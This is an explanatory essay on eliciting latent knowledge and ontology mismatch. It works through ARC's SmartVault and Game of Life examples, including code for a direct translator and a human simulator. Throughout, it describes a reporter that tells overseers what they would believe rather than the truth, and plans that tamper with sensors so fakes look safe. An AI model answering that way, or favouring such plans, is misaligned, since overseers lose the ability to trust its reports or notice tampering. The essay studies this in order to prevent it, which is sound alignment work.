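# Human concepts in the questions asked of AI systems: ontology mismatch in eliciting latent knowledge

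## What is a reporter asked, and what separates an honest answer from a convincing one?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem of training an AI model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its overseers cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example, a diamond in a guarded vault, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC).

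The knowledge is called latent because a model can use a fact to make its predictions without including that fact in its output. For example, if a model that outputs video correctly predicts what a camera will show after a thief has tampered with it, something inside the model presumably reflects the tampering, but nobody who watches the predicted video will learn of it.

The test question in the vault example is "Is the diamond still in the room?" People ask it using their own concepts, but the model may not represent the world in those terms. Philosophers and AI researchers use the word "ontology" for the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to represent the world. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement of the work by the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

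### The SmartVault

In a thought experiment, a building has many sensors and actuators (locks, motors, and other devices a computer can control) designed to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system operates them.

The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. People watch predicted footage and judge how good the outcome looks. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure searches many candidate plans for one whose predicted footage scores well.

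People judge the footage because they often cannot judge the plan. Some plans are simple enough to follow, but many are long combinations of actuator movements that no person could make sense of. One plan might guard the diamond, another might leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, and a third might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. If the footage looks the same, the search scores these plans equally.

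More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, partly because a capable enough system with a complicated enough plan may defeat them all. They also think an owner is already in a dangerous position if they have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. And they don't count on everyone declining to build systems that search over incomprehensible plans, because someone will have a strong incentive to build one if the approach works very well.

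### The reporter and its training

ARC's alternative is to ask the model. The predictor got the footage right, which it probably could not have done unless something in its computation reflected what had happened to the camera. In this loose sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, though ARC has no formal definition of the word.

ARC pictures the predictor as working in two stages, first inferring what is happening and then producing a video from that. The reporter is a second output that branches off after the first stage and answers questions in natural language. An owner who asks whether the diamond is still in the room and gets a "no" can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked or what happens inside the model.

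Training a reporter requires examples with correct answers, which people don't have in the hard cases, so the first proposal is to train on easy ones. The AI running the vault is weak enough that people can tell everything that happened from the footage and the list of actions, and they label each case. This AI may even attempt sensor tampering (any change that makes the sensors show a good outcome whether or not it is real), as long as the attempt is clumsy enough for everyone to notice. The hope is that a reporter that gets these cases right will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI is in charge. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding into human language may be the most natural way to answer.

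### A small Bayes net

To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues picture what happens inside the predictor as a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows show which depends on which. Each variable has probabilities for its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the rest.

A vault with three variables will do as an illustration, with invented numbers. D is true if the diamond is in the room. S is true if a screen with a picture of the diamond stands in front of the camera. V is true if the video shows a diamond, which happens whenever D or S is true, so arrows run from D to V and from S to V. Suppose the owner starts out 90% confident that the diamond will stay in the room and puts the chance of a screen at one in a thousand, independently of what happens to the diamond.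 The video then shows a diamond. By Bayes' rule,

P(D given V) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9999

and the owner is all but certain that the diamond is safe.

The predictor's net has one more variable, the plan, with arrows to both D and S. Suppose that under this plan the screen is certain to go up and the diamond has only a 2% chance of staying where it is. The video will show a diamond either way, so seeing it leaves the probability that the diamond is in the room at 2%. The owner also has the list of actions but can't follow it. The owner's net therefore fits the same footage but implies that the diamond is probably in the room.

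### Two reporters that agree in training

A direct translator is a reporter that maps the predictor's state into human concepts and answers from the result. In the toy example the mapping is trivial because both nets contain a D, but it can be harder. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The translator would then have to search the points for the diamond and check which of the person's categories its location falls under.

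A human simulator uses only what a person would see (the earlier footage, the list of actions and the predicted footage) and answers with what a person would conclude from it. It does not use the predictor's variables for the diamond or the screen. Christiano and colleagues describe the difference between an honest answer and a human simulator's answer as the difference between what a person *should* believe and what a person *would* believe.

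In an easy case, the weak AI drops a shutter, the robber gives up and leaves, and the footage shows the diamond on its pedestal. The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's state and answers "yes". The human simulator works out that anyone watching would think the diamond was there and also answers "yes", as does the person labelling the case. If the robber had walked out with the diamond in full view, all three would have answered "no". They would also agree about a clumsily placed screen, because the person would have noticed it.

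For the plan with the well-made screen, the direct translator answers "no", based on the predictor's 2%, while the human simulator answers "yes", based on the owner's 99.99%.

Nothing in the easy set favours the direct translator. Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting it in small steps to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. Two reporters that give the same answers on every training case have the same loss, and it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find. Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces people's mistakes and the direct translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues mostly set that problem aside and assume perfect labels, but they still cannot rule out the human simulator.

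If training does produce a human simulator, the owner still has the original problem. A plan whose tampering would fool a person gets both good-looking footage and a reassuring "yes" from the reporter, so the search still favours such plans.

### What counts as a failure

ARC's standard for a solution is that the model must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. To show that a proposal fails this standard, a critic has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong. The swapped diamond is meant to meet all three conditions. A model that can predict how people use the words "diamond" and "still in the room" has what it needs to understand the question. If someone has taken the diamond and left a replica, "yes" is clearly the wrong answer. And if the model predicts the footage correctly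 *because* of the replica, it very likely knows the diamond is gone.

An honest reporter can still be wrong, because it is judged on whether it reports what the predictor knows. If a thief deceives the predictor as well as the owner, a direct translator will incorrectly answer "yes", and ARC would not count that as dishonest.

The standard is also deliberately narrow. It covers questions that people already understand, in cases where someone who knew what was going on would find the answer unambiguous. A proposal isn't faulted for its answers in borderline cases, where even a person with all the facts would be unsure whether the word applies, or for failing to report events so far beyond human understanding that people have no way to ask about them. Christiano and colleagues think solving this narrow version may well be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, and they would start there even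 if it weren't.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC works on the problem by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter. A breaker describes a test case, a hypothetical world that specifies how the predictor and the people labelling the data reason. The builder says which reporter the training should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can object that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible, and can ask for more detail to show this. If the objection fails, the builder has to replace the proposal.

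A single plausible counterexample is enough to rule out a method, because ARC wants a method that works however far developers scale up their models and whatever those models learn. ARC worries that a method that works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to replace it. So the breaker doesn't have to show that the test case is likely. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks surely don't run one tidy Bayes net. But a predictor could reason that way about some part of the world, and they see no reason why that would make an honest reporter impossible. If anything, they expect messier predictors to make honesty harder to train.

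A proposal that loses this game on paper might still work on every model that anyone builds, so a loss is weak evidence about what would happen in practice. The Alignment Research Center accepts that its method may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models, because the method lets researchers get through many ideas quickly.

The human simulator was the counterexample to the easy-set proposal. The builder next proposes that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer now makes mistakes in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter fits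 the operator's labels as well as a direct translator would, but it still misses any attack that depends on physics no human knows.

So the builder brings in AI assistants to help people learn the missing physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent may acquire this knowledge with far less computation than any process that has to explain it to people. ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more computation than training the same system without safeguards. The builder's last idea in this series is to search automatically for the change to the human world model that gives the best predictions, and have people adopt it. In the worst case, the best model no longer contains "diamond" or "robber", and the people who adopt it can't tell which of its variables bear on their question. This is ontology mismatch, where a concept in one ontology has no simple counterpart in another. Christiano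 and colleagues also tried penalising reporters for features such as complexity or computation time. They found a counterexample to each simple penalty, although they thought some versions deserved more work.

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would be well on the way to solving the problem, or at least to understanding why it is difficult. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a turn to a more concrete goal: estimating a neural network's average output from its internal structure at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs. The part of the programme closest to the diamond example is mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag cases where an output looks good for an unusual reason, such as a hacked camera. In the more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher, giving his own view,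 writes that nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold. Neither post claims a solution to ELK.

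## What does "is the diamond still in the room?" assume about the model?

A direct translator can answer this question only if three assumptions hold. The person asking must have a variable for the diamond's whereabouts in their picture of the world. The predictor's variables must determine the value of that variable, so that some function maps the predictor's variables to it. And people, or a training process they set up, must be able to find that function. In the small Bayes net with the screen, the owner and the predictor both had a variable D, so all three assumptions held automatically.

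### Writing the function out

In the harder case that Christiano and colleagues describe, the person has a single location variable, L, and the predictor has one variable for each position in space. Write W(x, y, z) for what is at a position, and W for all these variables together. The translation is then

L = f(W) = region(x, y, z), for the position where W(x, y, z) = diamond

Here "region" assigns each position to one of the person's categories, such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack".

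The predictor is usually unsure which W is the true one, so the translator has to add up probabilities:

P(L = l) = the sum of P(W) over every W for which f(W) = l

Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.5% to each of four positions inside the vault, 90% in total to positions inside the pack, and 8% to positions abroad. The translator reports a 2% chance that the diamond is still in the room, although no single variable in the predictor has that value.

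A robber's pack moves, so "region" can't be a fixed table of coordinates and has to find the robber and the pack in W. The example also assumes that "diamond" is one of the values the predictor can assign to a position. If the only values were "carbon atom", "oxygen atom" and so on, f would have to recognise a diamond from the arrangement of its atoms, and tell the owner's diamond from any other. The less the predictor's variables resemble the person's, the more of the concept f has to define.

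The example also simplifies the person's model of the world. Christiano and colleagues note that a realistic human model would need more than a single location variable, because there isn't always exactly one diamond whose location is unknown. They expect a larger Bayes net could represent the more complicated relationships. The question also assumes that the variable keeps its meaning. If people adopt a better model of the world in which the variable labeled "diamond" stands for something else, they may keep asking the same question without noticing that its meaning has changed.

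### Why should the function exist?

Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they can't specify precisely what the translating functions should do, "or even why we should expect them to exist". What they offer is a sketch. The predictor and the person both make good predictions, presumably because each of their models corresponds in some way to reality. Call the correspondence from the predictor's state to reality g, and the one from reality to the person's variables h. Direct translation would then be one followed by the other:

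f(W) = h(g(W))

This is more a reason for optimism than a definition, since nobody can write down g or h. It also assumes that a model that predicts well must match reality part by part, but a person's model can predict well overall even if some of its variables correspond to nothing real. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to *actually* be happy. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world or in an accurate model of it determines whether they are happy.

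The concept of a tree, by contrast, picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so examining one tree tells you something about others. Wentworth argues that even an alien with a radically different model of the world could recognise this pattern, because its predictive power comes from the world and not from the human model. A diamond in a vault is surely more like a tree than a ghost, since it is a solid object that stays put unless something moves it, and many observations depend on where it is. So for this question it seems safe to assume that a function exists, even without a general theory of when such functions exist.

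ARC can postpone the general theory because its method requires the breaker to have only some cases in which it is clear what a direct translator would answer. Christiano and colleagues work out one such case in detail using Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid. If a training method fails there, it fails even though the right function exists. If a method passed all such tests, they would then look for cases in which it wasn't clear what the reporter should do.

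### Could anyone find it?

The labels on easy cases don't single out the translating function, since a human simulator fits them equally well. Christiano and colleagues still see some hope because people could inspect the predictor. They compare this to aliens who simulate our universe giving us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the result into video. Humanity might need tens of thousands of years to discover the rules of our universe from the inside. With the code, people could watch it run and match its parts to things they know, which might take only a few years. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it.

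*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* seeks to specify how people would recognise a correct match between a human concept and the model's internals, for any model a breaker might propose. An answer could serve as a loss function for training the reporter. If a single neuron tracked the diamond, researchers could look through the neurons by hand, but they would still have to rule out that the neuron tracked whether a *person would think* there was a diamond. The problem is harder when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, and hardest when that function is more complex than the predictor itself, because a reporter with that much freedom can easily make up the structure that people hope to find.

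### Three kinds of mismatch

The usual examples of ontology mismatch come from physics. People might think in terms of rigid bodies, simple fluids and "complicated stuff we don't quite understand", while an AI represents everything as atoms in empty space. Or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI models the world as vibrating strings. In both cases the AI's model is lower-level than the human one, so the translator has to build familiar objects out of much smaller parts.

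Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful for making examples but don't think it very likely. They also consider it one of the easier cases. Scientists who moved to the new physics step by step could keep track of how the new structures make up the old ones, and might well learn the new physics more efficiently than gradient descent would. A suitable penalty on the reporter would also probably make it fairly easy to favour the correct translation in training.

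An AI's concepts can also be higher-level than human ones. An AI might make long-term predictions using alien principles about sociology and the spread of ideas, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. One could still derive predictions about individuals from those principles, and a good model of this kind ought to predict what individuals will say. This is a problem for ELK because such predictions are most of what a human simulator needs. If someone asks whether a particular person is happy with an outcome, predicting that person's testimony may be easier for a reporter than working out the answer from variables that describe whole societies.

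Christiano and colleagues fear a "messy" mismatch most, by a wide margin. In this case the model's workings are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human concepts, and may not be anything a person would recognise as abstractions. They have trouble describing such a mismatch, as one would expect if the worry is right. Their suggestions include a model whose rules of thumb for how to think are tangled up with its beliefs about the world, and one that reasons from a mass of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy of parts and wholes. Mostly they worry about models that reflect the world usefully but that people lack the language to talk about.

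Christiano and colleagues base their argument on large language models as they were in 2021. Researchers who looked inside these models could recognise some of the structures and computations, but there were many others they could not. Christiano and colleagues thought the models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet located. They also thought some of the processing might be quite alien, with no short explanation, and that models might become harder to understand as they reached and passed human abilities. They acknowledge that this argument rests on how little researchers could understand, and that the optimistic stories are plausible too. Whether trained models contain human concepts is an empirical question.

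*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, had already argued that several problems of unequal difficulty shared one name. It distinguishes plain reduction, as when subatomic theory replaces atomic theory, from multiple realizability, where many different low-level arrangements can make up the same high-level thing, and from incommensurability, where two theories have no common terms in which to compare them. With plain reduction the translating function may be a short formula, and with multiple realizability it may be a long list of cases. Only incommensurability raises the possibility that no such function exists. For a messy predictor, the function may or may not exist. If the predictor's state determines exactly where the diamond is, but in a way that no person could ever write down, then the function exists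 and the assumption that anyone can find it is false.

### An agent that learns new physics

Researchers first noticed the problem while thinking about agents with goals. The earliest write-up that Christiano and colleagues know of is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is about an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores each possible state of the world by how desirable it is. The programmers write the rule in terms of the agent's current ontology. If the agent later replaces that ontology with a better one, the rule may no longer apply to anything, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

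For example, programmers might tell an agent that knows classical physics to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum picture of the world, atoms are no longer clearly defined in it and may not appear at all. The programmers could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which don't change, but de Blanc rejects this because an input is only a stand-in for what people care about, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. The SmartVault's owner has the same reason for not wanting a system that merely produces good footage.

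De Blanc proposes a map φ from states of the new ontology to states of the old one. The agent can then score a new state by translating it and applying the old utility function U, so the new utility function is U(φ(state)). The map runs in the same direction as ARC's translation, from the better model back to the one people understand.

To choose φ, de Blanc treats each ontology as a machine with a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent acts, the machine moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. Write T₀ and T₁ for the tables of transition probabilities in the old and new ontologies under a given action, A₀ and A₁ for the tables of sensor readings, and φ⁻¹ for a second map that leads from old states to new ones (it need not be an exact inverse). A good pair of maps should satisfy

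φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁ and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

and the same with the two ontologies exchanged. In words, you should be able to predict what an action does in the new model by translating into the old one, predicting there and translating back, and both models should lead you to expect the same sensor readings. Computer scientists call the ability of two systems to imitate each other in this way bisimulation. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the maps that make the total smallest.

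In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for a map from ten random starting points. The best one it found matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second cell to the old second cell and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. Under this map, only the rightmost of the five cells has any value, which is what most people would want.

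De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. Christiano and colleagues object that it would pick a map φ that reports a safe diamond even when the diamond is gone, as a human simulator would. Suppose that in state X the diamond is gone and somebody has tampered with the sensors so that everything looks like Y, the ordinary state in which the diamond is safe. In the human model, Y leads to more footage of a safe diamond, and the sensors will also show such footage in X. The bisimulation score is therefore best when φ maps X to Y. Mapping X to "the sensors are showing something false" would reproduce the human model's predictions less well.

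The corridor can't expose this weakness, because the agent always sees whether it has reached its goal. The objection shows that matching two models by their predictions alone can go wrong in the situation ELK is about. It doesn't refute the 2011 paper, which doesn't claim that its method works in the worst case.

### The diamond maximizer

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) include ontology identification among the open problems on MIRI's research agenda. They ask how to score a system by the amount of diamond in its environment if the goal refers to atoms and the record of the environment is a computer program that reproduces it. They point out that finding atoms in a program that uses an atomic model of physics is very different from finding them in one that models quantum physics.

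The fullest treatment of the example is *Ontology identification problem*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI on Arbital, a website he founded. It imagines a diamond maximizer, an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Yudkowsky chose diamond because the amount of it seems easy to define precisely, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

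The article starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be generating its inputs and favours the simpler ones that have predicted well. A program's output is easy to interpret because it is supposed to match the data from the agent's webcam. The computation that produces the output is a black box. It may contain an atom-by-atom model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that model.

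Suppose the designers restrict the agent to hypotheses that consist of classical atoms, in a format they know. Carbon is type 6, and each atom comes with a list of the atoms it is bound to. Diamond is then easy to count in every universe the agent can consider, but these don't include ours, where atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. It then tries to make diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer. In effect, it values only diamond whose carbon atoms have no smaller parts, which doesn't exist.

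The common-sense reaction would be to decide that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons and carry on. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has a candidate formula for it. One of his suggestions is to describe what carbon and diamond should look like in a model, for instance as things that bind to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and to search for matches each time the model changes. If the search finds several candidates, he would have the agent ask its programmers.

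Arbital also separates not knowing what diamond ultimately consists of from not knowing how a given model represents it. A realistic agent would think about aircraft in terms of wings and chemistry in terms of atoms, and would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. For ELK, the problem that matters is representation, because the owner of the vault could know everything about diamonds and still not know where the predictor represents them.

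A commenter under the article objects that the problem arises only because of the toy example. The commenter says everyone agrees that writing a goal directly into a hand-built ontology won't work, and that an agent that learned what "programmer" means from its observations could relearn it the same way after its model of physics changed. According to the commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently had the same response. The objection seems right about hand-written definitions, but it doesn't resolve ARC's version of the problem. ARC's reporter does learn its concepts from examples, and those examples fit "what a person would believe" as well as they fit the truth.

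### The pointers problem and model splintering

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* moves the difficulty from the agent to the person, whom it treats as an agent with a causal model of the world. Most of the variables in that model are latent, meaning that the person infers them and never observes them directly. People's values are mostly a function of these latent variables. People care about trees and other people's happiness, and hardly at all about the light that reaches their eyes. The problem is to identify which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the person's latent variables, if any do.

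An AI meant to help the person may therefore predict badly if it uses their model, but a better model may not define the things they care about. In ELK, the AI uses the better model, and the aim is to train a reporter that can translate from it into the person's terms. Christiano and colleagues consider the pointers problem essentially equivalent to ontology identification.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, studies what happens to a concept when one imperfect model replaces another. In his model splintering formalism, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. For example, someone who describes a gas only by its pressure, volume and temperature can't distinguish nitrogen from oxygen, but someone with a more detailed model can. A goal that mentioned only "the gas" now has to apply to both, and the old model doesn't specify how.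 Christiano and colleagues describe this as the other half of ontology identification. Armstrong assumes a partial translation that already works in the clear cases and asks how to extend it, whereas ARC is looking for that partial translation.

### What ARC changed

ARC replaced the agent that revises its goals with a predictor trained by gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues regard this as mostly a difference of framing, though a helpful one, since it ties the question to how developers now build AI. In their version, people want answers from a model that may have had an unfamiliar ontology from the start, and there is no ontological crisis or old utility function to preserve through it.

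ARC's narrow standard also limits the problem to clear cases. Earlier writers often wanted a translation that would still work in strange new states of the world, and they worried about edge cases. The Arbital article, for example, discusses whether a diamond maximizer should count carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons.

Christiano and colleagues considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification". After talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, they decided that their focus was different enough to need a new name, and they wanted one that would mean more to people in machine learning. They also doubted that anyone could state ontology identification precisely. It presupposes that the AI has a model of the world and draws inferences from it, and they saw no clean way to separate that from cases where the predictor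 runs its own learning or search process. They concede that because ELK is broader, a solution to it probably has to handle those cases too, so the older, narrower problem might be more productive to work on. They were unsure whether that problem made up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

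## How can a reporter trained on correct answers miss the concept?

In Conway's Game of Life, unlike in the vault story, Christiano and colleagues can write out both ontologies and both reporters as code.

Each cell of the grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, and three rules fix what happens at the next step:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
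- Every other cell dies or stays dead.

These rules are the grid's complete physics, and the predictor has learned them. It assigns a prior probability to every history of the grid that obeys the rules, discards the histories that don't fit the sensor readings so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. It then uses these probabilities to predict the next readings.

People in this example never see a cell. Their sensors only tell them how many live cells there are in each large block of the grid, 1,000 cells on a side. From changes in these counts they have inferred a list of objects:

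| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks at random | a collision of two objects |
| Stable | varies | stays still | active regions, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | stays still | active regions, 5% |
| B | 3 | goes back and forth | active regions, 3% |
| C | 6 to 8 | flickers | active regions, 1% |
| D | 5 | travels diagonally at speed 1 | active regions, 2% |
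| E | 13 | travels along a row or column at speed 2 | active regions, 0.1% |

"Active" and "stable" are catch-all categories for counts that people can't otherwise explain. A D is a glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. People reason about histories of objects much as the predictor reasons about histories of cells. They think objects are unlikely to depart from their usual behavior, and they rule out any history that doesn't fit the counts.

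### The two reporters in code

Every question has the same form: what is the probability that a certain object is at a certain place at a certain time? The direct translator looks up which cell pattern corresponds to the object, then adds up the predictor's probability for all the histories that contain the pattern there:

```
def direct_translator(ai_posterior, q):
    pattern = convert_pattern(q.object)
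    total = 0
    for cells in ai_posterior:
        if cells[q.time].contains(pattern, q.location):
            total += ai_posterior[cells]
    return total
```

The human simulator turns each of the predictor's histories into counts, works out what a person would infer from those counts, and averages the results:

```
def human_inference(counts):
    posterior = human_prior()
    for objects in posterior:
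        if counts_from_objects(objects) != counts:
            posterior[objects] = 0
    posterior.normalize()
    return posterior

def human_simulator(ai_posterior, q):
    total = 0
    for cells in ai_posterior:
        person = human_inference(counts_from_cells(cells))
        for objects in person:
            if objects[q.time].contains(q.object, q.location):
                total += person[objects] * ai_posterior[cells]
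    return total
```

In the published version, `human_inference` starts from the predictor's prior. That must be a mistake, because it would give people the predictor's knowledge of cells, which they are supposed to lack. The code above uses the human prior and fixes two smaller mistakes.

### A glider that isn't there

In an example with invented numbers, the counts change as if five live cells were crossing the view diagonally, and somebody asks whether there is a D at a certain place. Every history to which the predictor still gives any probability produces exactly these counts. Histories with a real glider have 10% of the probability. In the other 90%, a large machine made of cells switches some cells on and off so that the counts change just as they would for a glider. A person who saw the counts would be 95% sure of a D, because nothing on their list of objects behaves like the machine.

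The direct translator answers 10%. The human simulator calculates

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.95

and answers 95%. The two terms contain the same 0.95 because the simulator sees each history only through its counts, and the counts are the same with or without a glider.

In an easy case, the same counts come from a quiet part of the grid where no such machine could be. Histories with a real glider hold 95% of the predictor's probability, and the person labelling the case is also 95% sure. Both reporters answer 95%, so this case doesn't distinguish them, and neither did the easy vault cases. A reporter can get every training answer right by learning "the counts look like a D", which differs from "there is a D" only where the counts mislead people.

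*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a forerunner of the appendix, describes a more elaborate machine of this kind. People send a glider through a region to find out whether anything is there, and protect its path with thick walls of motionless cells. An adversary turns part of a wall into "soup", a constantly changing mass of cells that regulates its own cell count to match that of a motionless wall. The adversary can then deflect the glider while everyone believes the walls are intact, and a reporter that relies on the cell counts will wrongly confirm that belief.

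### Why simplicity can favour the wrong reporter

If the answers don't separate the two reporters, some other feature of the training has to. Developers can add a penalty, so that gradient descent minimises

loss on the questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. Both reporters have zero loss (assuming perfect labels), so the one with the smaller penalty wins, however small λ is.

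Christiano and colleagues first consider penalizing the reporter's complexity, roughly the amount of information needed to specify it. This looks promising because the human simulator has to contain the person's entire model of the world, while the direct translator only needs a definition of each concept. In the Game of Life, the comparison is between `convert_pattern` and `human_inference`. `convert_pattern` has to store every cell of every pattern, so it grows in proportion to the size of the objects, while `human_inference` consists mostly of rules about how objects behave, which grow more slowly.

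Suppose that the person's rules and method of inference take 10,000 bits to write down, and that a pattern takes one bit for each cell in the area it covers. A glider fits in a 3-by-3 square and has 16 arrangements, counting its directions of travel and the shapes it passes through. Storing all 16 takes 144 bits, so the direct translator is much simpler than the human simulator. If a D were instead a pattern covering a million cells, storing it would take a million bits, but the rule "travels diagonally at speed 1" would be no longer. The person's model would need perhaps 20 more bits for each number that had to run up to a million, so the penalty would select the human simulator.

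So a complexity penalty would probably work with the small objects in the table. The appendix claims only that it could fail if the objects were large enough.

Christiano and colleagues make the same argument about computation time. The direct translator has to compare every cell of a pattern with the grid, which takes time proportional to the pattern's size. The human simulator spends most of its time checking object histories against the counts. If the objects were larger, people would presumably use coarser counts, and the checking time would grow more slowly than the number of cells.

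The argument also assumes that getting the counts from a cell history takes little computation. This isn't obvious, because counting the live cells in a block requires looking at every cell in it, including those nowhere near the D. The assumption is reasonable if the reporter can reuse counts that the predictor has to calculate anyway to predict the sensor readings.

### How far can penalties go?

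Outside the Game of Life, the human simulator's complexity also depends mainly on the size of the person's model, which stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The direct translator has to relate the predictor's model to the person's, however different the two are. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room as the predictor's model changes from rigid bodies to molecules, then to atoms, then to fields. Each new layer makes "person" a longer function of the predictor's variables. They admit that this example isn't particularly realistic and can't go on forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But they find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing deep learning models.

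Developers could try to favor honest reporters by training a separate reporter for a single question. An honest reporter would then need to define only a few concepts, while a human simulator would still need most of the person's model. One trustworthy answer could also help check a more general reporter. Training on a single question lets the penalty work with larger predictors, but if the predictor is large enough, translating even one concept can still incur a larger penalty than using the whole human model.

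A penalty on computation time is more promising. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking at many of them to answer a question takes a long time, and the human simulator may again be faster. But the predictor has already done the difficult inference about what is going on, and the direct translator can reuse the results. The human simulator has to do its own inference in the person's model, and the real world is full of inference problems that nobody can solve exactly. If the simulator needs more and more computation to avoid mistakes in training, translation may become the faster way to get the right answers.

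This depends on the training questions. If they require only easy inference, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, and translation will need more once the predictor is big enough. Hard questions aren't enough either, because both reporters might fail on a question that depends on breaking a code. The developers would need questions that are hard for someone reasoning from the sensors but easy for someone who has the predictor's results. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such a dataset exists, and they thought this approach offered much more hope than the others they had considered. They would even accept a reporter that wasn't fully honest, as long as the one using the least computation had to contain a direct translator.

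*Musings on the Speed Prior*, an essay written in reply, is more sceptical. If you penalise computation time strongly enough, you get a lookup table that memorises the training answers and is useless for anything else. To prevent this you have to penalise complexity as well, and then the direct translator may again lose because it is too complex. The essay adds that a preference for speed can damage a model in other ways. Suppose a model learns to simulate balls bouncing around in a box, and in training each ball hits only its near neighbours. The fastest model checks for collisions only between those neighbours, so it fails once the balls mix. The essay still concludes that favouring faster models probably improves safety, though it may reduce performance.

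One way to make simulation harder is to compare the simulator's answers across many cases. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and a harmless-looking feature of some plans, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, helps to corrupt the camera. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence, while people assign 1% to each. The footage will look fine about half the time, and when it does, a person will find the two explanations equally likely. A human simulator will therefore report tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in another 25%, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. Someone who noticed this discrepancy could penalise it.

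A more sophisticated bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide this pattern. To do so, it would have to find where people's expectations are wrong, which might require running the enormous predictor many times. But a model only twice the size of the person's might reveal the same errors with little computation. Christiano and colleagues call their argument here "very far from watertight", and think some consistency check may still give an honest reporter a large advantage.

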